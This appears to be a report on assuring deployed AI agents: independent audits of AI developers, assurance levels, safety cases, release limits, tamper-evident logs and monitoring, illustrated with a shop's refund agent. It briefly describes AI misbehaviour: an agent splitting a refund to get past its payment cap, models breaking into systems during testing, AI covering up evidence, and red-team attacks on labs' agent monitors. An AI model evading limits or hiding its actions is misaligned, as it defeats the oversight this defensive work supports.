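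The shop can do the same with complaints and near misses from a limited trial. It should give the developers some of the resulting scenarios so they can fix the agent, and keep the rest for the final test. Once the developers have seen a scenario, the shop needs to replace it with a new one.

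## Independent audits: access, independence and the right to publish

A shop that builds its own agent can hold back test scenarios, read every log and check its live records. A shop that buys an agent from a vendor usually can't, so it depends on the vendor to do this work and report the results honestly. An independent auditor can reduce that dependence if the auditor sees unpublished evidence from the vendor and is free to report the findings. Most of what is known about such arrangements comes from the largest AI developers, two of which agreed in autumn 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

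### What an outsider adds

An outside auditor has no product launch to protect and has not spent months working from the developers' assumptions. Having to share records with an outsider can also lead a company to find problems before the outsider has looked at anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff discovered the fourth break-in by the company's models while assembling material for the non-profit evaluator METR, when they noticed records that an earlier search had missed.

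Outsiders also find faults that insiders have missed. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026 in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee did the work at Anthropic, while a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did it at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. In the shop example, the equivalent would be paying someone to try to get a split refund past the script that adds up payments.

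A company may revise its claims during a review. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, then reviewed a revised version it received in March, and listed the differences between its two reviews. Readers could therefore see what had changed, which they could not have done if Anthropic had published only the later version.

### What an auditor needs

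Anthropic has set four conditions for anyone who evaluates its most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026). Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, financial and operational independence from the company, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Auditors also need enough time and the freedom to choose their own methods.

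Without access to private records, an auditor of the refund agent could not learn how many test batches the vendor threw away before one showed no failures, or how many customers have complained. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of leading developers see the insides of models, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. Because some of this information is legitimately secret, they suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An auditor of the refund agent could likewise read customer complaints in the vendor's office and take away only the counts.

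The auditor's control over methods matters because a vendor can influence the result without hiding anything. If the vendor provides 300 recorded conversations and none involves a claim above €200, the auditor can confirm every pass without seeing the approval rule applied. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to define the measures and criteria, and to change the scope when they find something unexpected.

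One person rarely has all the skills an audit needs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. She says neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Technical evaluators are scarce. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

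Time limits how much even skilled auditors can cover. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of that size to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread. He is right that six people cannot audit the whole company, but they can answer a narrow question well, as long as their report does not present the answer as a verdict on the rest of the company.

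Financial independence is the hardest condition to meet. An auditor paid by the company it audits may lose its next contract if its verdict is harsh. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient firm, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want other ways of paying for audits explored urgently. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations instead of fees. But auditors can also have career ties to AI companies. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and although that experience is a good source of expertise, the waiting periods would cover moves like hers.

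A reader can turn these conditions into questions for any audit report. The answers below are for an invented audit of the refund agent.

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the auditor see that a customer cannot? | The vendor's summary of its tests | Tool settings, complaints, and logs of every test run, including discarded ones |
| Who chose the tests? | The vendor supplied the conversations | The auditor wrote some and drew others at random from live use |
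| Who did the work? | Only the firm's name | Two named people, one who tests agents and one who audits payment systems |
| How long did they have? | No answer | Fifteen working days |
| Who paid, and what else does the auditor sell to the vendor? | The vendor, which also hired the firm to design the controls | The vendor, which paid in advance and buys nothing else from the firm |
| Who could block or cut the report? | The vendor approved the text | The vendor could remove only personal data and passwords, and the report marks each cut |
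| What did the auditor ask for and not get? | No answer | Records of the approval queue, so the report draws no conclusion about refunds above €200 |

The last question is easy to forget, but without an answer, readers can't tell whether "we found no unapproved refunds" means that the auditor searched the payment records thoroughly or that it was never allowed to see them.

### Four levels of assurance

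Two honest audits can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. They designed the levels for developers of "frontier" systems, meaning those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors rely on what the company provides at low levels and take less for granted as the level rises.

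| Level | What the audit requires | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some outside scrutiny, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has the properties claimed for it | Yes: the peak of practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Whether claims about the company's wider risks hold up, still with some trust in its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
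| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions about systems, procedures and risks | A firmer conclusion about the whole company, though not that it has been truthful throughout | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to expose serious deception | Also that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

If the levels are applied loosely to the refund agent, an AAL-1 auditor would test the copy that the vendor provides and accept the vendor's word that it matches the live agent. At AAL-2, the auditor would also compare the copy's settings with the live ones, read the vendor's incident records and talk to its engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the vendor had prepared a well-behaved version for the audit and falsified its records to match. Brundage and colleagues say the technical and organisational means to do this for large AI developers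 do not exist yet, and they call for research and early trials.

An audit's assurance level describes how far to trust its conclusion, which may be unfavorable. For example, an AAL-2 audit might establish with little doubt that the refund agent leaks addresses. A vendor that advertises "audited to AAL-2" without giving the findings therefore tells the shop very little about the agent.

AAL-2 and above cover the organisation because a sound model can still cause harm in a badly run company. Brundage and colleagues describe an "abstraction error", which is drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only one part. They say that risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during testing, so an audit restricted to released products would not have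 covered them. At the refund agent's vendor, an auditor might check who can change the prompt outside working hours and whether anyone has to rerun the tests afterwards.

Audit findings also become outdated, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. They propose occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, a fresh review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that change often. The shop's scope statement already follows the same principle.

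Staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC helped write the proposal. All three organisations assess AI systems and could gain work or influence if developers adopted it. But the proposal would also constrain them through an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which could revoke a firm's accreditation.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

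In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that the assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. METR's response to the estimate is a useful example of how to read a qualified audit opinion, although the estimate concerns catastrophic harm and so has little bearing on refunds.

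Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. An auditor can accept the overall estimate while rejecting several of the supporting claims, and METR came close to doing so.

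Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

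How long an agreed finding of low risk remains useful depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do great damage, the finding becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. If it is low because of a strong safeguard, the finding could still hold after an upgrade. Suppose one auditor rates the refund agent "low risk" because its payment tool blocks large refunds, and another gives the same rating because the model never tried to make one. Only the first auditor's conclusion is likely to hold after the vendor switches models.

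Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight, and their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, that version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Veto power can still mislead the public even if every published review is uncut, because people wouldn't know that a suppressed review existed, as with the hiring audits that some New York employers never posted.

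METR had far more evidence for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. The reviewed section covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

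A companion analysis used interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of company data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI assistance was a large part of the reason. Chan and Huamani report that the team had some internal disagreements and that the finding might not extend to messier work. METR could "confidently" rule out growth in computing power as the explanation, which would have been hard using only public information.

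The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them does not isolate the value of access. The November terms were better for readers in one respect, because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic could still remove any non-public information, and its removals kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

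In October, METR set out terms that it wants developers in general to accept. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an engineer might not criticise a safeguard in front of the manager who approved it. Timely publication matters because a report that appears after customers have moved to a model's successor can no longer affect whether anyone uses that model.

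### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will also place a team of six at OpenAI, for four months. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
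|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and monitoring systems, for agreed claims and periods |
| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that is infeasible to share, risky for security or protected as intellectual property |
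| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with special conditions for anything learned from staff |

Those special conditions are the most restrictive part of Apollo's terms. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's statement that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from office rumour, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to surprise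 the company, such as an engineer's remark that a monitor had been switched off for a month.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the agreements fall well short. She says their scopes are very narrow, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

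Von Arx has the stronger argument about the promise, since an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague. The work may still be valuable, because it will test specific claims that evidence can contradict. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo calls the pilot a first step towards broader rights.

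Programme names hide large differences between evaluators working with the same company. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. Goodfire's work is therefore partly a service to the developer.

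Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrowly defined work and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier, although Anthropic says it may extend SecureBio's rights after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Because the "independent evaluators" of a Claude model could be in any tier, readers need to know which one to tell how much information the evaluators had and whether they could publish without approval.

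Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to run evaluations and adversarial tests. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's standard of independence rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. If Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's products, an unfavourable finding could hurt that business, even if Faculty's testers never think about it. A report from Faculty should therefore disclose both Faculty's and Accenture's dealings with Anthropic.

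METR differs from a firm of that kind on payment, but its independence is also limited. It relies on Anthropic for access, and companies choose who evaluates them. Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

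Developers have some reason to fear leaks. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, and in August METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key to public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. It keeps its team at Anthropic separate, so that even METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects cannot see the team's material. Such precautions make wide access easier to justify than a general right for the developer to cut the report afterwards, because they protect confidential information without removing findings from the report.

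### The White House accord

The superintelligence accord that the White House released on 29 September commits companies to some outside assessment. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. According to Desai, developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks that emerge, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the response.

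The committee is a sensible provision, because a team could suppress a report criticising it if no one else received it. But Desai points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One signatory could give six evaluators free use of its internal tools for months while another paid a consultancy to read a policy document, and both could say they had kept the commitment. OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds that plausible, and takes it as a sign that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

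### Who should do the auditing

Desai wants accredited firms to fill the gap. She argues that accountants and security assessors have spent decades working out rules on competence, conflicts of interest and quality review, and that AI evaluation could adopt them. An assessor would disclose its commercial relationships before the work begins, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality checks. Readers would have reason to doubt the verdict of a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing. She also wants the requirements to suit smaller developers, who could not afford an audit designed for the largest.

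Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assessments, so her remedy would bring her firm business. Most of the disclosures she proposes are good regardless of who makes them. But accreditation is less of a safeguard than she suggests, because the audit firms that compete on "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports also work under professional rules. She also welcomes AIUC's combined offer with the AICPA, which pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1. This is more promising because it includes AIUC-1's technical tests.

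Like METR in its work with Anthropic, specialist nonprofits can provide people who study model behaviour full time and do not charge the client. With no client income at stake, they can publish a reluctant agreement like the one in October. But their capacity is limited. METR concentrates on catastrophic risks at a handful of developers, so a shop with a refund agent could not expect an audit from it. Donors' interests may also shape which risks get attention, and common but undramatic harms could easily go unexamined.

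The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-society organisation, focuses on that last problem. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York's law on hiring tools, which it says appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. CDT's argument also applies to the refund agent. An auditor hired by the vendor will probably check whether the shop loses money, while customers would want to know how often the agent turns down refunds they are owed, and their complaints about that may never reach the vendor.

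Government evaluators do not depend on repeat business from developers, and a legislature could give them the right to demand evidence that a company would rather keep private. CDT's list of current proposals includes a government body that would approve systems before release. UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 have already shown what public testers can contribute. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed to keep up. They also want auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence, and a government office is exposed to political influence.

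They propose letting private and non-profit auditors do most of the work under an oversight body whose standards need government approval. This seems the most practical arrangement, because it uses scarce specialists where they already work and lets someone disqualify a careless auditor. It would work much less well if companies could still choose their auditor, set the audit's scope and keep the result to themselves.

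### What carries over to buying a finished agent

Little of what METR concluded about Anthropic applies directly to the refund agent. METR examined catastrophic risk at the company that makes the model, and the vendor then added its own prompt, tools and permissions. The shop cannot learn from a "low" rating for Mythos 5 whether the agent splits refunds. METR's doubts about Anthropic's internal monitoring are also no reason to think that the vendor's refund tool lacks a limit.

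Vendors will also not give a small customer's auditor a laptop and a desk for months, and auditing a refund agent does not require it. An auditor could learn most of what the shop needs to know from the tool settings, the logs of past tests, a random sample of live conversations with personal data removed, and an hour alone with an engineer who works on the agent.

The shop should read the reasons for a favourable opinion before the opinion itself, and check whether they would still hold if the model changed. It should ask for the full report under a confidentiality agreement, because the company may have left out of the public version examples that would change a reader's mind. The contract can require the vendor to announce changes to the model or the tools and to say which audit findings no longer apply.

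A small shop has little power to insist on any of this. A large retailer or an insurer has more, as does a trade association that commissions and pays for one audit for all its members. If customers pay, the auditor's next contract depends on them, though the vendor still controls what the auditor can see. If the shop can get only one concession, it should ask for a list of what the auditor requested and did not receive. The vendor can supply that list without revealing any secrets, and the shop will know which parts of the agent it has to test itself.

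## From test results to a decision to release

After testing, someone at the shop has to decide whether the refund agent may deal with real customers. The shop has 300 clean conversations, the results of direct calls to its tools, a record of attempted attacks and perhaps an auditor's report. Each covers a different part of the agent's behaviour, and large parts remain untested. The decision depends on what conclusions these results support together and on how much the shop and its customers could lose if something goes wrong in the untested parts.

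### Writing down the claim

"The agent is safe" is too vague to support, because hardly any result could contradict it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends a bounded claim that names the versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions, authority and acceptable risk. The shop's claim might read:

> The 1 December release may answer 5% of customers who write in English or German. It may refund up to €20 per order without approval. We expect its wrong payments in ordinary use to cost at most €2,000 a month.

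The shop can then set out what supports each part.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumption | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay more than €20 on an order without approval | Direct calls to the refund tool, including several small payments on one order | The live tool has the same settings as the test copy | Two customers writing about the same order |
| It mishandles at most 1% of conversations | 300 clean conversations based on past emails | The grader catches nearly every violation | Conversations that resume days later |
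| It cannot look up another customer's order | Direct calls to the lookup tool | No other tool can reach the data | Details that staff paste into a conversation |
| A fraudster can rarely obtain a false promise | An attacker succeeded on 2 of 100 orders, with 64 attempts on each | Real fraudsters are no more capable | Attacks in other languages |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns against adding up evidence that shares a weakness. If the same language model graded both the ordinary conversations and the attacks, a blind spot in that model could hide failures in two rows of the table.

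A named person should accept the risk of each untested item. The head of customer service can accept the risk of losing €2,000 if the money would come out of that department's budget. A leaked address harms a customer, so the person who accepts that risk should be responsible for customer data and have the power to keep the agent offline.

The shop also needs a reason for choosing 1%. For tasks with no agreed right answer, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests showing that the AI system is at least as safe as an existing alternative, within a margin fixed in advance. The shop's alternative is its own staff. If they mishandle 2% of refund requests under the same grading, a 1% limit would be an improvement. But the comparison understates the agent's risk in one respect, because the agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone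 notices.

### Safety cases and paper safety

The shop's claim and table are a small safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted it later, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

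Unlike a checklist, which records whether each item is present, a safety case has to explain why the items together make the claim true. To justify line 4 of its old checklist in a safety case, the shop would have had to argue that a sentence in the prompt makes the agent resist planted instructions. Anyone writing that argument would have noticed that there was no evidence for it.

Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on tests of the finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the case for their safety.

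The main weakness of a safety case is that it can become paperwork too. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case that declared it safe. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts the findings of his official review in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The manufacturers took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. It left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. Few people at the aircraft's home base knew it existed, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

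Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wants them to be short, written in-house with the people who operate the system, and framed as an argument that "the risks are controlled", with the remaining problems marked. At the shop, the staff who approve refunds should help write the case because they know how slow the queue gets and what impatient customers do.

People who write a case for their own system also tend to look for evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building such cases, requires a documented search for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the argument. It also uses a counter-case that argues for the opposite conclusion. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording these doubts and tries it in two case studies. A card for the refund agent might note that the €20 limit does not count store credit.

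Outside reviewers can find gaps in a safety case that its writers no longer see. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers praised the argument as unusually explicit, but it did not define "severe harm", and they could not tell whether "model" included tools and memory, how long the argument stayed valid, or whether anyone had used it to decide whether to release the model.

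They also rejected the premise that severe harm would require the stealth of a highly skilled human. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The shop cannot spare four person-months, but it could have a sceptical colleague spend a day reviewing its one-page case.

### Limits in place of evidence

Testing alone would take far too long to show that the agent's failures are rare enough. After 300 clean runs, a failure rate of up to 1% remains plausible, by the rule of three. The shop can instead limit the damage from each failure and the number of failures that can happen.

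| Limits on the agent | Failures a month at 1% | Most that each can cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 per order, all 200,000 conversations | 2,000 | €200 | €400,000 |
| €20 per order, all 200,000 conversations | 2,000 | €20 | €40,000 |
| €20 per order, 5% of conversations | 100 | €20 | €2,000 |

The test evidence is the same in every row. With the €200 limit and full traffic, the shop would need about 60,000 clean conversations to bring the total down to €2,000 by testing alone.

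These figures cover wrong payments in ordinary use but not attacks by a fraudster, who would reuse any wording that worked. If all 10,000 conversations in the trial produced a wrongful €20 refund, the loss would be €200,000. A daily ceiling on the agent's total payments would limit the loss even then. The figures also exclude leaked addresses and false promises, which a refund cap would not prevent.

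Making actions reversible helps in a similar way. If the agent schedules each refund for the next morning, a script can look for suspicious payments overnight and staff can cancel them. Honest customers then wait a day longer for their money.

Human approval is harder to get right than it looks. Jenkins and colleagues write that real oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the case, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. An employee who sees only "Refund €180: approve?" lacks that information.

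The other difficulty is the number of approval requests. If a third of conversations involve a claim above €20, the 5% trial produces about 110 requests a day, which a small team can read properly. At full traffic there would be about 2,200 a day, and tired staff would probably start approving them without looking. The shop would then have to raise the cap, so it needs better evidence about the agent by then.

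A gradual release can supply that evidence. The first month of the trial produces 10,000 real conversations. If the shop checks the payment records for all of them and finds no wrong payment, the upper limit on the rate of wrong payments falls from 1% to 0.03%, or 60 a month at full traffic. This works only if the shop assigns customers to the agent at random, since a trial on the easiest requests would provide little evidence about the rest. The shop should also relax only one of the agent's limits at a time, so that it can tell what caused any new failures.

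*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) turns this into a general rule. An agent's authority may grow as evidence accumulates, up to a limit set by whoever is responsible for the agent, and should shrink when the evidence weakens or no longer applies. Companies are more likely to neglect reducing authority than expanding it, because by then people depend on the agent. The shop should therefore decide before launch what will reduce the agent's powers. For example, it might take the agent offline after one leaked address, or return it to the previous stage after five wrong payments in a week.

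### When a result expires

Test results and audit findings describe an agent only as it was when it was examined. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) describe an agent that staff had built for the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how anyone would know if it stopped working correctly, and who would receive the alert, nobody could answer.

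An agent can get worse even if its owner never changes it. The model's developer may update the model, a document index may go out of date, or an outside service may change the format of its data. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that all three assumptions can fail for AI agents. If the shop's vendor uses AI to revise the prompt every day, nobody will have time to keep a safety case up to date by hand.

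The shop can list in advance which changes require a retest and what to repeat.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor switches to a newer version | All test conversations and attacks |
| Prompt | Someone adds "be generous to loyal customers" | Conversations about refunds and promises |
| Tool | The agent can now issue store credit | Direct calls to the tool, and every route that leads to it |
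| Permission | The cap rises from €20 to €50 | Direct calls, and conversations about sums near the new cap |
| User group | The agent starts to serve French customers | Conversations and attacks in French |
| Incident | A customer receives a stranger's address | The failed case, variations on it, and the test that should have caught it |

Agents that learn are harder to fit into such a list. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* counts changes to an agent's stored memory and learned skills among the changes that matter. An agent that remembers past conversations changes a little with each one, so no single event triggers a retest. The shop could clear the memory after every conversation, or retest on a schedule with a copy of the agent's current memory.

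### Records that can explain a failure

After an incident, the shop has to find out what happened before it can choose the right retest. In the sofa case, an investigator could see the three payments in the log but not why the agent had made them.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for a useful investigation. The record must show what the agent did, including the details of each tool call and its result. It must also show the context, such as blocked attempts, retries and approvals. For example, it might show that the agent first tried to pay the full €540, hit the limit, and then split the sum. The record must contain enough to decide whether the agent followed the policy, and to trace who or what was responsible. Investigators must also be able to trust that nobody has altered it.

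One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the log never records approvals, nobody can tell from it whether a €350 refund was approved. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third verdict alongside compliance and violation. The shop can test its log before release by staging a violation and asking a colleague to reconstruct it from the records alone.

Some logs have no protection against tampering, some only accept new entries, and some link their entries mathematically so that changing one breaks the links after it. The strongest logs also have digital signatures that an outsider can verify. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. At a minimum, the refund agent should not have permission to edit its own log.

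Keeping good records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, software that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks, though the attackers did not adapt to it, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Reconstructing events without records works much less well. One method hides statistical signals in agents' text so that investigators can identify which agent wrote what. Its attribution score was only 21.5% to 24.5% when the researchers removed all the agents' names.

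Detailed logs also hold customers' addresses and complaints, so they create a privacy risk. Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving different people access to different layers of the record and keeping routine data for less time than evidence of an incident.

### Readiness checklists and continuous assurance

Several proposals from 2026 try to turn all this into a routine. Before release, the checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* requires a complete test in a copy of the live environment and a procedure for undoing the agent's actions. After release, it adds alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and a way for users to report failures. It also advises companies to write the lessons into the agent's prompt, memory or tools, which would trigger a retest under the shop's rules. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a literature review that did not test the checklist.

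*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a single readiness decision that draws on test results, legal compliance and the organisation's governance. This would stop a team from releasing an agent based on its test scores alone when nobody is responsible for running it. A company that adopts the idea should not let good governance documents make up for a failed test.

Levy and Berger favour continuous assurance, repeating checks on a schedule and after relevant changes. Each agent has a "readiness contract", a short list of observable conditions: its sources are reachable, its tools return the expected fields, its output has the right structure, and it has a current owner. They built a prototype auditor from a customised chatbot and tried it on six scenarios they wrote themselves. Its findings matched the expected ones in all six, but they did not measure how many failures it would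 miss or how often it would raise false alarms.

The prototype reports "unknown" when it lacks evidence, which is better than a forced pass or fail. But its checks mostly test whether the agent still works. An agent that splits refunds has working tools, well-formed replies and an owner, so it would fail the audit only if someone had added the sofa case to the contract's sample conversations. The auditor is also a language model, and Levy and Berger acknowledge that it can degrade in the same ways as the agents it checks.

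A company that adopts any of these proposals will still have to work out many details. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that existing assurance frameworks give little guidance on how to assemble an agent's action records, monitoring results, human overrides and retest triggers into something a reviewer can examine.

### Testing beforehand or monitoring in use

Some of this evidence suggests that release should depend more on monitoring than on prior tests. One month of the trial gives the shop 10,000 real conversations, compared with 300 simulated ones. Real customers raise complaints that no tester imagined, and the agent has less reason to treat these conversations as part of a test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing are making it harder for researchers to evaluate the most advanced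 models.

The argument is convincing for wrong payments. The cap limits the loss, the payment records show it, and the shop can correct the fault before expanding the trial. Months of extra testing would cost more than the €2,000 at stake.

The argument fails where harm is fast or permanent, because monitoring detects a failure only once it has begun. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that released faulty code in August 2012. Within 45 minutes the code sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost over $460 million. A leaked address is a smaller harm, but the shop cannot take it back from a violent former partner, so the control that prevents the leak has to work before the agent starts serving customers.

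For some systems, testing just before public release is too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can do harm as soon as its developer has it, because thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR therefore recommends testing before widespread internal use, stronger security and internal monitoring, and more disclosure about unreleased models. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, but not sufficient. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026, which supports METR's argument.

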